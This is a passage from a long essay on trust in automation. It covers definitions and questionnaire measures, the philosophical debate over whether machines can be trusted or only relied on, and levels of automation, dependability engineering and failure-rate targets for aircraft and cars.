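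In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) misquotes Mayer and colleagues as defining trust as a "willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of a machine". Mayer and colleagues wrote "another party", as Lee and See's accurate quotation confirms. Sheridan also omits two parts of the definition: that the action must be important to the trustor, and that the willingness does not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party.

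The missing clause about monitoring matters most for autonomous systems. A driver who is willing to let the car steer only while she watches the road would satisfy Sheridan's version, but probably not the original. His version also makes it look as if Mayer and colleagues had decided that a machine can be the other party. They left this open, and the misquotation hides the need to argue for it.

Sheridan's own definition, in the same article, combines even more ideas. He describes trust in automation as a propensity to submit to vulnerability and unpredictability and still use the automation. He says researchers can measure it by what people say they intend or by what they do. He thus combines a trait, a willingness and a behaviour, which Lee and See had tried to keep separate.

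Such slips can do harm because a favourable attitude and a willingness to be vulnerable may not always go together, as the operator with the bonus shows. A researcher who quotes the willingness definition and then hands out an attitude questionnaire has not measured what they defined. It is hard to say how common this is. Jieun Lee writes that nearly all studies of trust in automation since 2004 have followed Lee and See's definition, while Haritz and colleagues name the willingness version as the most common. They can't both be right about the wording, and neither gives a count.

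### What the questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the best-known questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). They took words that people associate with trust and distrust and had people rate them for trust in general, between people, and between people and machines. The three sets of ratings were similar enough that the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. They then wrote 12 statements for people to rate from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system".

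None of the 12 statements is about whether the person would accept being harmed if the system failed. The closest is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome, which is a prediction. A driver could strongly disagree with it because she thinks a crash is very unlikely, and still refuse to take her eyes off the road. Familiarity isn't trust either, since people can be very familiar with a machine they know is unreliable.

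Researchers also measure trust in other ways. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 116 measurement approaches and sorted them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signs. A behavioural measure might record how often people follow a system's advice, and a physiological one might record their heart rate. Both can reflect things other than trust, a problem that questionnaires avoid. Behaviour also depends on workload and self-confidence, as Lee and See warned, and a driver's heart may race because the road is dangerous even though she trusts the car.

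Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, examined how researchers design experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They treat vulnerability as a key element of trust, along with positive expectations and the idea that trust is an attitude. They found that researchers do not commonly build their definition of trust into the experiment, which can lead them to claim too much and makes their studies hard to compare. For example, researchers may define trust as requiring vulnerability and then run an experiment in which participants lose nothing when the system gives them bad advice.

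Other researchers have tested whether the questionnaires work even as measures of attitude. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 1,485 people observed interactions with a self-driving car or a chatbot that was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. They found that the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues needed improvement, and that trust and distrust behaved as separate attitudes that a person can hold at once. Researchers often reverse the scores on the distrust items and combine all 12 items into one score. A driver who trusts her car on an open motorway but is very wary of it near roadworks could then get the same middling score as a driver who has no strong feelings about her car.

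That experiment was a reasonable way to test whether a questionnaire can detect differences in attitude. But its participants were onlookers, and the car could not have hurt them. Tests of this kind don't show whether a questionnaire predicts what people will risk.

### When participants have nothing to lose

The 1995 model helps explain what such studies miss. In that model, people take a risk when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. Suppose three operators' trust in a pump is 3, 6 and 9 on an invented 10-point scale. If a failure would at worst waste some imaginary milk, the perceived risk might be 1, and all three would leave the pump on automatic. An observer would conclude that they trust it equally. If a failure would cost each of them a month's pay, the perceived risk might rise to 5, and the operator whose trust is 3 would take over by hand.

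Low stakes can therefore hide large differences in trust. When stakes are low, whether people use the automation can also depend on factors such as boredom or curiosity about what the automatic mode does. The operator whose trust is 9 might run the pump by hand for an hour just because it is more interesting.

Participants in the milk plant experiments did have something at stake. In Jieun Lee's first replication they received a flat fee of 2,460 yen a session, with no bonus or penalty, but she reports that they cared a great deal about their scores. The six students in the original experiment also had some money to gain. They left the pump on automatic only 11.67 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent in Lee's first replication and 27 percent in her second, neither of which paid a bonus.

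The studies can't establish that people keep control for themselves when money is involved, because they also differed in country, decade and probably in how the simulated plant was set up. The large gap between the two unpaid groups shows that something besides the bonus affects how much people use the automation. Jieun Lee suggests that people are more used to automation now, and that some operators may have turned to the automatic mode because they found manual control hard.

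She also points out that operators in a simulation know they are safe, and contrasts her results with a study of professional rail operators, for whom predictability was an important factor in trust. A signaller moving real trains may well care more about knowing what the automation will do next. But professionals also have training and years of experience that students lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk.

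Studies without stakes can still show that a misleading display lowers people's ratings, that one kind of fault does more damage than another, or that people who doubt their own skill rely on automation. These findings describe attitudes and choices under the conditions tested. They do not show how many of the same people would be willing to let the machine act if its failure could injure them, and they give little basis for estimating that number.

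Ethics limits the danger to which experimenters can expose people, and few have tried anything like the study in which a robot guided people through a staged fire evacuation. Experimenters can create a real loss more easily with money. They could also use money to test the earlier case in which two owners rate Martin's chances equally but decide differently. An experimenter could find operators who give the pump the same odds of failing, then ask how much of a bonus each would stake on the pump and on an ordinary bet with those odds. If the operators' stakes differed only on the pump, that would be evidence of a willingness to be vulnerable to the pump in particular, which a rating of its dependability cannot provide.

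## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose an experimenter ran that test and found that some operators would stake less on the pump than on an ordinary bet with the same odds. Many philosophers would still deny that the other operators trusted the pump. These philosophers think people can trust only other people and can at most rely on machines.

The philosopher Annette Baier set the terms of this debate in 1986 by distinguishing trust from reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door every day at five to twelve, and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague stays home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no complaint against him, having only relied on him. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed,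 having trusted him. Baier thought we can only rely on objects, not trust them, and most philosophers after her have treated the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust.

People can also rely on each other without trust. One of Baier's examples, quoted in *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023), is the blackmailer, who relies on his victim to pay.

Baier held that a belief in the other person's goodwill turns reliance into trust. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism and expect no goodwill at all. Later philosophers replaced goodwill with other things, such as a commitment the trusted person has made. Richard Holton located the difference in the attitude of the person who trusts. He saw trust as part of a "participant stance" that we take towards other people, in which we praise them, blame them and hold them responsible. His main example is the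 trust fall, in which you let yourself drop backwards into other people's arms. You will resent them if they step aside, but it would make no sense to resent a mattress for being too thin, even if the fall bruised you just as badly.

### The argument against trusting machines

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this tradition to AI. Ryan was objecting to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as its makers.

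1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect them to act out of goodwill towards you or because they have a commitment to you.
2. Acting out of goodwill requires caring that somebody is counting on you, and an AI system cares about nothing.
3. Having a commitment requires understanding it, choosing whether to honour it and answering for breaking it, and an AI system cannot answer for what it does.
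4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it, which is all that some theories of trust require. He argues that these theories describe reliance, and gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, but they don't trust him.

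This example supports the first premise less than it seems to. Mayer and colleagues also deny that people trust each other when they cooperate only under a manager's threat, but their reason is that the threat removes most of the risk. A better test would be an employer who treats his staff well only out of habit, which could lapse at any time. If his staff knew this and were still willing to depend on him, it would be much less obvious that they lacked trust in him.

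The second premise is safer. Ryan limits his argument to AI systems built for particular tasks, and many current systems can do far more than those of 2020. But being able to do more tasks does not by itself give a system feelings.

Ryan defends the third premise partly by pointing to what would happen if we gave it up. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that when a machine learns, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for its actions. Ryan replies that somebody must be responsible. He says that if a fault in the decision-making of a Level 4 or Level 5 car caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car was autonomous. He also warns that calling AI trustworthy helps companies shift blame onto their products. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that trust in a machine is impossible,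 since a driver could trust her car and still sue its maker after a crash.

Ryan also says that people who claim to trust AI have misplaced their trust. But misplaced trust is still trust, as when someone trusts a fraud. His argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that machines cannot *deserve* the kind of trust we give to people. It doesn't settle whether a driver who looks down at her phone trusts the car or only relies on it.

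*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* sets a stricter standard, drawn from sociology. It treats trust between people as a mutual commitment and quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who held that when I rely on someone I remain the judge of what he does, but when I trust him I give up that position. Hertzberg also held that I cannot trust a person while distrusting him in certain respects. By this standard Helen, who would let Martin handle any tax return but not a dispute with a bank, does not trust him at all. The standard rules out trust in cars, but also most of what colleagues call trust.

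Ryan adds that betrayal requires an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint people but not betray them. One of his own examples counts against this. He says he would feel betrayed if a friend got drunk and gave away his secret, even though the friend meant no harm. Betrayal may still require someone who could have known better, which would still exclude robots.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

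Ryan does not object to trusting the people and companies that make a machine. Perhaps drivers who say they trust their cars are trusting the makers. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes such trust as "linear but indirect": the user depends on the technology and, through it, on engineers.

Disasters show whom people had been trusting. In 1907 a half-built bridge near Quebec City collapsed and killed dozens of workers. Most of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and public confidence in the whole profession suffered. Nickel finds that after more recent failures, such as the bridge collapse in Genoa and Volkswagen's emissions scandal, people seem to have distrusted companies and government regulators as well as, or instead of, engineers. The driver of a self-steering car may have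 no idea who wrote its software or who approved it for sale, so it is not very clear whom she is trusting when she trusts "the people behind it."

This reply explains blame well, but it is less good at explaining how people decide whether to use a particular machine. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether it is still sound after so much use, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Likewise, a driver might have complete faith in a carmaker and still refuse to let a second-hand car steer because a garage has refitted its front camera slightly out of line. Another driver might think the carmaker's boss is a liar and still take her hands off the wheel, because the car has driven her to work for a year.

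Nguyen also argues that the makers of machine-learning systems often can't fully understand or control them, so trust in the system can't just be trust in its makers. A defender of the reply can answer that the driver may be trusting the makers to test what they don't fully understand, and not to sell it until they can vouch for it.

### A thinner kind of trust

Some philosophers apply the word "trust" to machines but define it less demandingly. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts Nickel's proposal that trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretion to settle a question such as a diagnosis, whether or not the system has goodwill. On this account, a doctor who checks every recommendation against current guidelines does not trust the system.

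This definition fits the levels of driving automation. A driver who watches the road in a Level 2 car keeps the final decision about where the car goes, while a passenger in a Level 4 car gives it up. The definition also lets us say that someone trusts badly. The article gives the example of a patient who accepts good advice from a sound system merely because the system is convenient. The patient would accept bad advice from an unsound system just as readily if it were as convenient.

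One difficulty is that people sometimes give up discretion because they have no choice. Someone whose only way home at three in the morning is a driverless taxi may grip the door handle all the way. She has left every driving decision to the car, yet it would be odd to say she trusts it. The article can avoid this result because it defines trust as a disposition based on an assessment of the system, and one ride she had to take doesn't show that she has such a disposition. But then trust depends on her state of mind as well as on who makes the decisions.

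### What people in fact do

People may take the same attitude to machines as they do to each other, whether or not philosophers would call it trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, treat this as a separate question from whether machines can really take part in a relationship of trust. They cite a preprint whose participants were happy to speak of trusting an AI system but found it odd to speak of trusting the moon or the number five.

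The comparison is weak because the number five doesn't do anything for people, so the participants may only have been noticing that AI systems do. Asking about a climbing rope or a lift would have been more informative. If "I trust the lift" sounded just as natural, we could learn little from the result about whether people credit AI with good intentions.

Everett and colleagues have better evidence in people's attitudes to autonomous weapons. People strongly distrust these weapons, even though they could be more efficient than soldiers, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. So people do judge some machines by more than how well they work. Everett and colleagues call this side of trust "moral trust", and note that it requires only that people *treat* a machine as a moral agent. Ryan could accept all of this and reply that people are mistaken. The findings matter to designers,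 who have to deal with users as they are, but they can't show whether a machine deserves moral trust.

### Trust as not asking

Nguyen's reply goes further, because he doesn't think trusting an object requires being mistaken about it. He accepts that people sometimes trust others for their goodwill or commitments, but argues that there is a second form of trust, an "unquestioning attitude", which we can take towards a rope, a phone or the ground.

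Someone who crosses a pavement and then a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground in both places, since she puts her whole weight on it. But in Nguyen's sense she trusts only the pavement, because she thinks about something else while walking on it, whereas in the field she tests each step.

He models this attitude on Holton's account of resolutions. According to Holton, a person who resolves to give up smoking has an intention not to smoke and a second intention not to let the first one waver. Trust similarly has two layers. A driver who trusts her car's steering is disposed to accept straight away that it will follow the next bend, and to turn aside any doubts about this. If the car wobbles slightly, she doesn't stop to consider whether the wobble matters. Strong enough evidence can still make her doubt the steering, and if the car crosses a lane line she may grab the wheel.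 Trust varies in strength because these dispositions do.

The second layer separates trust from inattention. Nguyen follows Katherine Hawley in recognising a neutral state between trust and distrust. A hiker in this state may walk along a path without thinking about it, but she has no resistance to doubt and starts looking down at the first bumpy patch. A driver who nods off from exhaustion may be like the hiker, because she has stopped questioning the car only by ceasing to think about anything.

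Trust of this kind also doesn't always match what a person believes. Novice climbers often know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but still can't stop worrying. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from higher up. Nguyen lost this kind of trust after another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. He thought no worse of the average driver and still had to rely on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer take them for granted.

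This is a good description of total trust as a state of mind. A thousand uneventful miles may make a driver bored with the danger, as practice falls do a climber. But each practice fall tests whether the rope will catch the climber, which is what she needs it to do. Miles of open motorway don't test how the car handles roadworks, though they may leave the driver just as unworried there.

Trust in Nguyen's sense allows some kinds of checking. His example is a researcher who studies how memory fails and suspects her own in general, but still trusts it because she never doubts her recollection of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a driver could have her car inspected every year, or read critical reports about its software, and still trust it completely on the way to work. She would stop trusting it only if she began to question it at each bend. The driver of a Level 2 car must therefore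 rely on it without trusting it in this sense, because she has to keep questioning it on the motorway, as the walker questions the ground in the muddy field.

Nguyen doesn't think people should avoid the unquestioning attitude. Nobody has enough attention to question everything, and an experienced climber climbs better because she isn't thinking about the rope. But the benefit comes from removing checks, so it always carries a risk. He describes a modern form of gullibility in which people are too quick to build new technology into their thinking and habits. His main example is Google Search, which can change how it works without its users noticing. A car that receives new software overnight raises the same problem, because its driver learned not to question the old version.

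Nguyen also tries to explain why people speak of objects betraying them. We feel betrayed by our own hands or memory when they fail, though neither promised us anything, because we had counted on them as working parts of ourselves. He thinks we can feel the same about a tool that has become part of how we act. He says he would only be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed.

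The bookshelf is a problem for Nguyen's theory. Most people never question whether a shelf will hold their books, so by his definition they trust it. Yet he follows Baier in treating betrayal as the sign of trust, and a shelf that fails does not betray them. Not questioning a thing seems to be different from making it part of oneself, and the feeling of betrayal seems to go with the second. Nguyen says he is only modestly confident in the details of his account, and this detail needs repair. The unquestioning attitude is still real and important for anyone who designs cars, whether or not a car's failure counts as betrayal.

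In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Wittgenstein to describe trust as a primitive stance towards people, objects and surroundings that comes before we can form justified beliefs. This account fits a toddler's trust in the ground better than an adult's trust in a car, since the adult already has many beliefs about machines when buying one.

Part of this dispute is about words. Simpson argues that people extend the word "trust" to new cases so freely that it is a mistake to look for a single attitude that it names. If he is right, a driver can trust her car in Nguyen's sense but not in Holton's, and there is no further fact about whether she *really* trusts it. Deciding what "trust" means would still leave open who is to blame when the car fails.

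### Who has wronged the driver?

Suppose the woman on the motorway looks down at her phone, and the car steers into a barrier where the road divides, breaking her arm. Baier, Holton and Ryan would all say that the car has not wronged her. A much more sophisticated machine might not wrong her either. Herman Tavani, whose example Ryan discusses, imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when his wife urgently needs to reach a hospital, and then resists his attempts to take the wheel. He says he would feel let down, but that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

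If trust in the car is trust in its makers, the answer depends on what they knew and told her. If they knew the system misread such junctions and sold it under a reassuring name anyway, they wronged her, even though she should have been watching. If they tested it carefully, warned her plainly and missed a fault nobody could reasonably have foreseen, perhaps nobody wronged her. She might still be owed compensation, since the law can make a company pay for harm without finding that it behaved badly. Ryan insists that somebody must be responsible, which is easier to accept as a claim about who should pay than as a claim about who betrayed her.

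If trust means giving discretion, the car's level of automation matters. In a Level 2 car, she gave the system a decision that its maker had told her to keep. Had the same failure happened in a Level 3 car, under the conditions in which the maker had invited her to hand that decision over, it would have been much more like a broken promise.

On Nguyen's account, the crash would feel to her as if her own hand had slipped. The account doesn't identify a wrongdoer, and he says he is not trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism. Evidence that people treat machines as moral agents might explain why she shouts at the dashboard, but it wouldn't show that the machine deserves blame.

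People can also be wronged without having trusted anyone. The two officers in the patrol car in Fairfield had placed no trust in the Tesla or its driver, and they may have the strongest complaint.

### What remains of the definition

Most of Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable applies to a machine without benevolence, because the willingness is the driver's. She expects the car to do a particular thing that matters to her, and she can be willing to depend on it whether or not she can watch the road.

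Believing that something is benevolent is one of the things that can lead to trust, but it isn't part of the definition. A driver can be willing to depend on her car because she thinks it steers well, even if she has no view about whether it is benevolent.

Helen is vulnerable in fewer ways when she trusts a car than when she trusts Martin. He could take advantage of her trust by stealing her client, whereas a car that steers badly gains nothing from her inattention. But the company that made the car might take advantage of her trust, for example by exaggerating what the car can do to sell more cars. So she needs evidence about the company's honesty as well as the car's reliability. A good record on the road is evidence that the car is reliable, but she can learn more about the company's integrity from how it has reported past crashes.

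The phrase "another party" in the 1995 definition does not easily apply to machines, because it requires apparent volition. This requirement also excludes the weather. Nguyen too doubts that farmers trust the weather, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the weather is so plainly independent of us that nobody tries to make it part of themselves. Anyone who extends the 1995 definition to cars has to drop the requirement of volition, and then either find another way to exclude the weather or accept that a farmer can trust it.

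Even with that change, the definition would describe a different state of mind from Nguyen's. By the standard that Mayer and colleagues took from Luhmann, people trust only if they recognise that they might be let down. For Nguyen, a driver who never thinks about her steering clearly trusts it, while one who keeps considering the danger does not yet trust it. Engineers who want people to trust a machine could therefore be aiming for a user who knows the risk and accepts it, or for one who has stopped thinking about it.

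## How did engineers come to aim at systems that need no checking?

An engineer who wants people to stop checking a machine can try to change how they feel about it, or can improve the machine until it needs no checking. Engineers who chose the second approach first had to decide which jobs to give the machine. The best-known early answer came from ten American psychologists planning research on air traffic control. Paul Fitts edited their report. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?"

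### Dividing the work

The report's answer was a list of 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

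Taken literally, the list means designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. A controller would still judge which of two aircraft in trouble should land first, while a machine calculated their arrival times.

But the list describes the machines of 1951, and the report warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. A designer who follows the list will give machines another job each time they become better at it than people, and will rarely have a reason to give one back. In 1963 Jordan objected that comparing people with machines this way leads engineers to "design the man out of the system". Fitts had already seen the problem in 1962, when he wrote that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. He argued that being unable to build the machine only shows how little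 psychology we know.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe in mechanical terms. This reply is weak because Fitts and his colleagues were describing the technology of their time when they wrote that no machine could reason inductively. De Winter and Dodou themselves mention that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers.

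They are more convincing when they argue that the 1951 group did not want to remove people. Fitts and his colleagues recommended giving operators active work to keep them alert and aware of the traffic. The group also advised "great caution" about assuming that people can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. Lisanne Bainbridge later included this difficulty among the "ironies of automation".

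However, the same doubt can support the opposite policy. If people are bad at watching machines, a designer can give them a more active role or build a system that doesn't need them to watch. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, drew attention in his foreword to the view that men are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that designers might do well to leave most of the monitoring to machines. He expected some readers to disagree and thought research could settle the question. So part of the case for machines that nobody checks came from doubts about people as checkers, rather than from confidence in the machines.

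### From a scale to a ladder

The 1951 report also described four ways to run air traffic control in future: fully automatic control, automatic control with a person monitoring, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with machines handling data. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a finer, ten-level scale in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan reworded it in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and researchers usually quote that version.

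Suppose a driver is stuck behind a lorry. At level 1 she gets no help from the computer. At level 2 it offers her every option, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it overtakes if she approves, and at level 6 it overtakes unless she says no within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it overtakes without asking. At level 7 it always tells her afterwards, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 it decides whether to tell her. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores her. The top level was a little milder in 1978, when the computer decided whether to do the job and whether to tell the human.

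The scale measures how much authority the computer has, not how well it uses it. A car that swerves at random and ignores its driver is at level 10. A car could drive in exactly the same way at levels 7, 8 and 9, because those levels differ only in the information the driver gets.

Even so, readers can easily assume that level 10 on a 10-level scale describes the best machine. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the field of robotics still treated full autonomy as the ultimate goal. He thought researchers should aim for a "perfect five" in the middle of Sheridan's scale. In *Driverless Dreams*, Stayton (2015) found that journalists and many researchers regarded complete autonomy as the most valuable future for cars, or even the only one worth discussing. He argues that official scales such as NHTSA's leave out other ways of combining a driver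 with a machine.

This ambition is older than the scales. In August 1925 a car with nobody at the wheel lurched down Broadway in New York while an operator in a second car steered it by radio. The next year, newspapers described a similar car as if it drove itself. For the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors built a model of America as it might look in 1960, with largely automated cars on its motorways. Numbered levels probably strengthened the ambition by making partial automation look unfinished. A Level 2 car can seem like a Level 5 car that isn't ready yet, even if its designers never meant it to drive alone.

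Autonomy may not increase along a single scale. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) describes it as a collection of separate capabilities, such as taking the initiative and handing a task back gracefully. A car that steers well but gives its driver only one second's notice before it stops steering is strong in one capability and very weak in another. Sheridan and his colleagues had made a related point in 2000, when they applied levels of automation separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a car can monitor every blind spot automatically and still leave the decision to overtake to the driver.

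### How engineers try to make a machine deserve it

A machine that runs without human checking, such as motorway steering that the driver never has to watch, must do its job very well. Engineers call this quality dependability. In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo quote a standard definition by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, under which dependability combines reliability, availability, safety, security, survivability and maintainability.

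Engineers designing an automatic steering system begin with a specification, which sets out what the steering must do, what it must never do and where it has to work. For example, it must keep the car in its lane on any dry motorway at up to 120 kilometres an hour, and must never turn the wheel sharply at that speed. All later work depends on this document, so if it omits temporary yellow lane markings, the steering could meet the specification and still drive into roadworks.

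Engineers then add redundancy, so that a single broken part cannot cause a crash. Suppose a steering motor fails once in 1,000 hours, and the car can steer with either of two motors. If the motors fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both motors, such as water in a shared connector, the chance of losing both that way is one in 100,000 an hour, which is ten times higher. Redundancy helps even less when two computers run the same faulty program, because they may make the same mistake at the same moment.

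Fault analysis searches for such weaknesses. Engineers can work upwards from each part, asking what would happen if it broke, or downwards from an accident, asking what could cause it. The second method produces a fault tree. The top of this tree is "car leaves its lane", which could happen if both motors fail or if the camera misreads the lane without anyone noticing. If the camera does that once in 1,000 hours, the company would gain almost nothing by fitting a third motor.

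Testing shows whether the real car behaves as the analysis predicts. The engineers drive it on a track and in simulation, and deliberately cause faults, such as by cutting power to one motor at full speed. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program steers only when it detects the lane *and* the driver has switched it on, the tests must show that the program stops steering when either condition alone is false.

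Unlike tests, which cover only the cases somebody tries, a formal proof can cover every possible case. Engineers write both the program and a requirement as mathematical statements, then prove that the program always meets the requirement. They might prove that a car's program never commands more than three degrees of steering at motorway speed, whatever the camera reports. The proof would not show that three degrees is too much on ice. It would also be very hard to prove that the car recognises every child who runs into the road, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of what a child looks like to a camera.

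In certification, someone formally vouches for the result. Engineers often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An aviation regulator must approve a new type of airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. European authorities also approve new types of car before sale, but in the United States manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards.

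These methods have made aircraft and many other machines much safer. They work best when engineers can predict the conditions the machine will face. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that full autonomy is in a sense the idea that engineers have completely understood the task and its surroundings before the trip begins. But people want autonomous systems largely for conditions that nobody has fully foreseen, which are hard to specify.

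### What the failure rates mean

Regulators and standards bodies set some requirements as failure rates. For large civil aircraft, these rates come from official guidance on rule 25.1309 in both American and European regulations. For cars, they come from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

| Field | What the target limits | Highest rate per hour | One event in |
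|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Each possible failure that would be catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion flight hours |
| Aircraft | Each possible failure that would be hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million flight hours |
| Aircraft | Each possible failure with major but lesser effects | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 flight hours |
| Cars | Random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal with the strictest rating, D | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
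| Cars | The same for a safety goal rated C | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Aircraft had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them.

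The resulting limit is very strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A particular catastrophic failure whose probability just meets the target would have about a 9 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet.

The figure for cars allows ten times as many failures per hour, and there are far more cars. If ten million cars each drive for 300 hours a year, a part that fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour will fail about 30 times a year across all of them.

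The car figure is also limited to hardware that breaks at random, such as a chip that burns out. Software doesn't wear out, and its mistakes are there from the first day, so ISO 26262 sets rules for how engineers write and check it. DO-178C does the same for aircraft, with stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm, and assigns no failure rate to the software. A camera can also mistake a white lorry for the sky when nothing has broken. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. A car's hardware could therefore meet the 10⁻⁸ target while its software caused crashes much more often than that.

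The ratings in ISO 26262 also depend on the driver. Engineers rate a hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fault that an alert driver could easily correct may get a lower rating. If nobody is watching the car, the driver can't be relied on to correct the fault, so the same fault may need a stricter target.

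These are all measures of risk, not of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* observes that research on people and machines often replaces vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which suit engineers better because engineers can express them as probabilities. A low failure rate may be an excellent reason to accept being vulnerable to a car, but the rate doesn't depend on how the passengers feel. In the 1995 model of trust between colleagues, a lower failure rate can reduce the risk a person perceives, so she may rely on the car without trusting it any more than before.

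### "Trusted" in computer security

Computer security uses the word "trusted" in its own way, which often misleads outsiders. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo quote the security engineer Ross Anderson, who defined a trusted component as one "whose failure can break the security policy". A trustworthy component, by contrast, is one that won't fail.

A car that receives software updates might use a small program to check that each one comes from the manufacturer. If that program fails, a criminal could install any software, including software that disables the brakes. The program is therefore trusted in Anderson's sense, even if nobody at the company has confidence in it. The radio's volume control is not trusted in this sense if it is properly isolated from the rest of the car, however well it works.

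In this sense, a component is trusted if its failure could compromise the system's security, whether or not the component is reliable. A company that advertises a "trusted platform" may mean only that a great deal would go wrong if the platform failed. Security engineers try to keep the trusted parts few because a small set is easier to examine thoroughly. They call the minimal set on which the whole system's security depends the trusted computing base.

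Degli-Esposti and Arroyo add that a dependable system may still not be trustworthy. They compare being dependable to applying a policy, and being trustworthy to writing one. A phone app could follow its privacy policy perfectly even if the policy let the company sell its users' locations. Making the app more reliable would not help those users, who need someone competent and well-disposed toward them to write a better policy.

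### Did machines become more autonomous?

Mindell's history suggests that engineers often expected full autonomy and then built something else. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) reports several of his cases. In one, engineers and scientists thought for decades that fully automated submersibles would be a step forward from risky human dives. As underwater communications improved, they found that a submersible did better with even a little contact with people on the surface.

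Apollo's planners at first expected the flights to the moon to be automated, with the astronauts as passengers. In the end the astronauts carried out many critical functions, including the landings, and the computer gave them finer control. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, but their pilots still make small corrections all the time and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

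Mindell also told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than American ones, mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. Apollo's digital computers let NASA include the astronauts more flexibly. This is a good reason not to assume that the most automated machine is always the most advanced.

His cases show that people were useful alongside the machines of the time, which is a weaker conclusion than that machines need people. The astronauts' views also influenced Apollo's design, and they had an obvious interest in being more than passengers. Some machines have also lost their operators. Most lifts once had an attendant, and some metro lines have run without drivers since the 1980s, though in much simpler surroundings than the sea or a busy street.

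Mindell expected fully autonomous cars only in controlled places such as Disney World, university campuses and military bases. That forecast was too narrow, since Waymo's taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Company staff can advise the cars remotely, which fits his broader claim that the most advanced vehicles still have a person somewhere in the network. But that is a much weaker claim, because it counts a person who answers an occasional question from a control room, which is not the job an airline pilot does.

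Mindell is a source for the history of total trust as well as a critic of it, because his argument depends on the claim that engineers have repeatedly expected machines to work alone. He does not claim that all engineers did. In 2015 he said most car companies were not pushing for full autonomy and named Google as the main exception.

### Was it about trust at all?

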